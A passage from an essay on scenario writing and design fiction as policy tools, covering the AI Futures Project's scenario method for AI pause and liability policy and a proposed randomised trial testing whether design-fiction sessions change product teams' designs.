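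The AI Futures Project found a similar gap while writing a scenario. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and it became one of their policy priorities. Writing the scenario caused a documented change in the project's priorities, although the same people wrote both the story and the policy.

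The AI Futures Project also uses the method to criticize proposals to make AI companies legally liable for harm. In its example, a company must decide whether to keep using a system it does not trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a liability law makes little difference to the decision. A supporter of liability could reply that the law is meant for ordinary accidents, not this emergency. The AI Futures Project accepts that reply and says the two sides would then at least be arguing about which future is more likely.

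One reader objected to the advice that each character in a scenario should follow its own interests, because real leaders often act on impulse. Kokotajlo answered that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally if the writer argues that the leader probably will. Another reader pointed out that many scenarios assume somebody has the authority to order a pause. Both objections are reasons to write several stories. The AI Futures Project itself says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the method's biggest risk, and that a policy can pass the test and still be bad.

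Unlike scenario planning, scenario scrutiny tests a single plan before anyone commits to it. A scenario in which 3,000 payments go wrong on a Monday can show that two officers would not be enough, even if nobody predicted that it would happen.

### A randomised trial of product teams

None of these scores would show whether design fiction changes products. To test that, researchers could randomly assign product teams to three groups. Teams in one group would spend two hours making and discussing a fiction about their own product, such as a complaint form or a set of customer reviews. Teams in the second would spend two hours on a checklist of harms, and teams in the third would carry on as usual. The checklist group is needed because any two hours spent thinking about harm might help.

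1. Before the draw, each team saves its current requirements and lists the changes it already plans to make.
2. A statistician outside the company draws lots among teams with similar products and launch dates. Teams that share a manager or much of their code go into the same group, so that ideas do not spread between groups.
3. Facilitators follow a fixed script, and each session includes someone with the authority to change the product.
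4. Six months later, an outsider collects the new requirements and a description of the product as it then works, and removes every mention of the sessions.
5. Assessors who do not know the groups count the design changes that would reduce a harm and that the team had not already planned.

The main result would be the share of teams with at least one such change in the working product, not counting promises in documents. Researchers should register this measure in advance and analyze every team in its assigned group, even if the team skips the session. Teams with a deadline are the most likely to skip, and leaving them out would make the sessions look more effective than they are.

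The assessors should also judge how much each change matters, since a team could add a warning that nobody reads. Some changes may do harm, for example if engineers remove a feature that disabled claimants depend on. Researchers could follow the products for another two years and record incidents, but serious ones would probably be too rare for a useful comparison.

The main obstacle is the number of teams the trial would need. Suppose 30 per cent of teams would make a qualifying change without any session, and design fiction raises this to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers would need about 93 teams in each of the three groups, or roughly 280 in all. If the checklist achieves 40 per cent, showing that design fiction beats it would take about 390 teams in each group. Google held about 70 workshops in seven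 years, so several companies would have to take part, or a government could ask its software suppliers to. A pilot with 15 teams in each group would be far cheaper, but it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 80 per cent.
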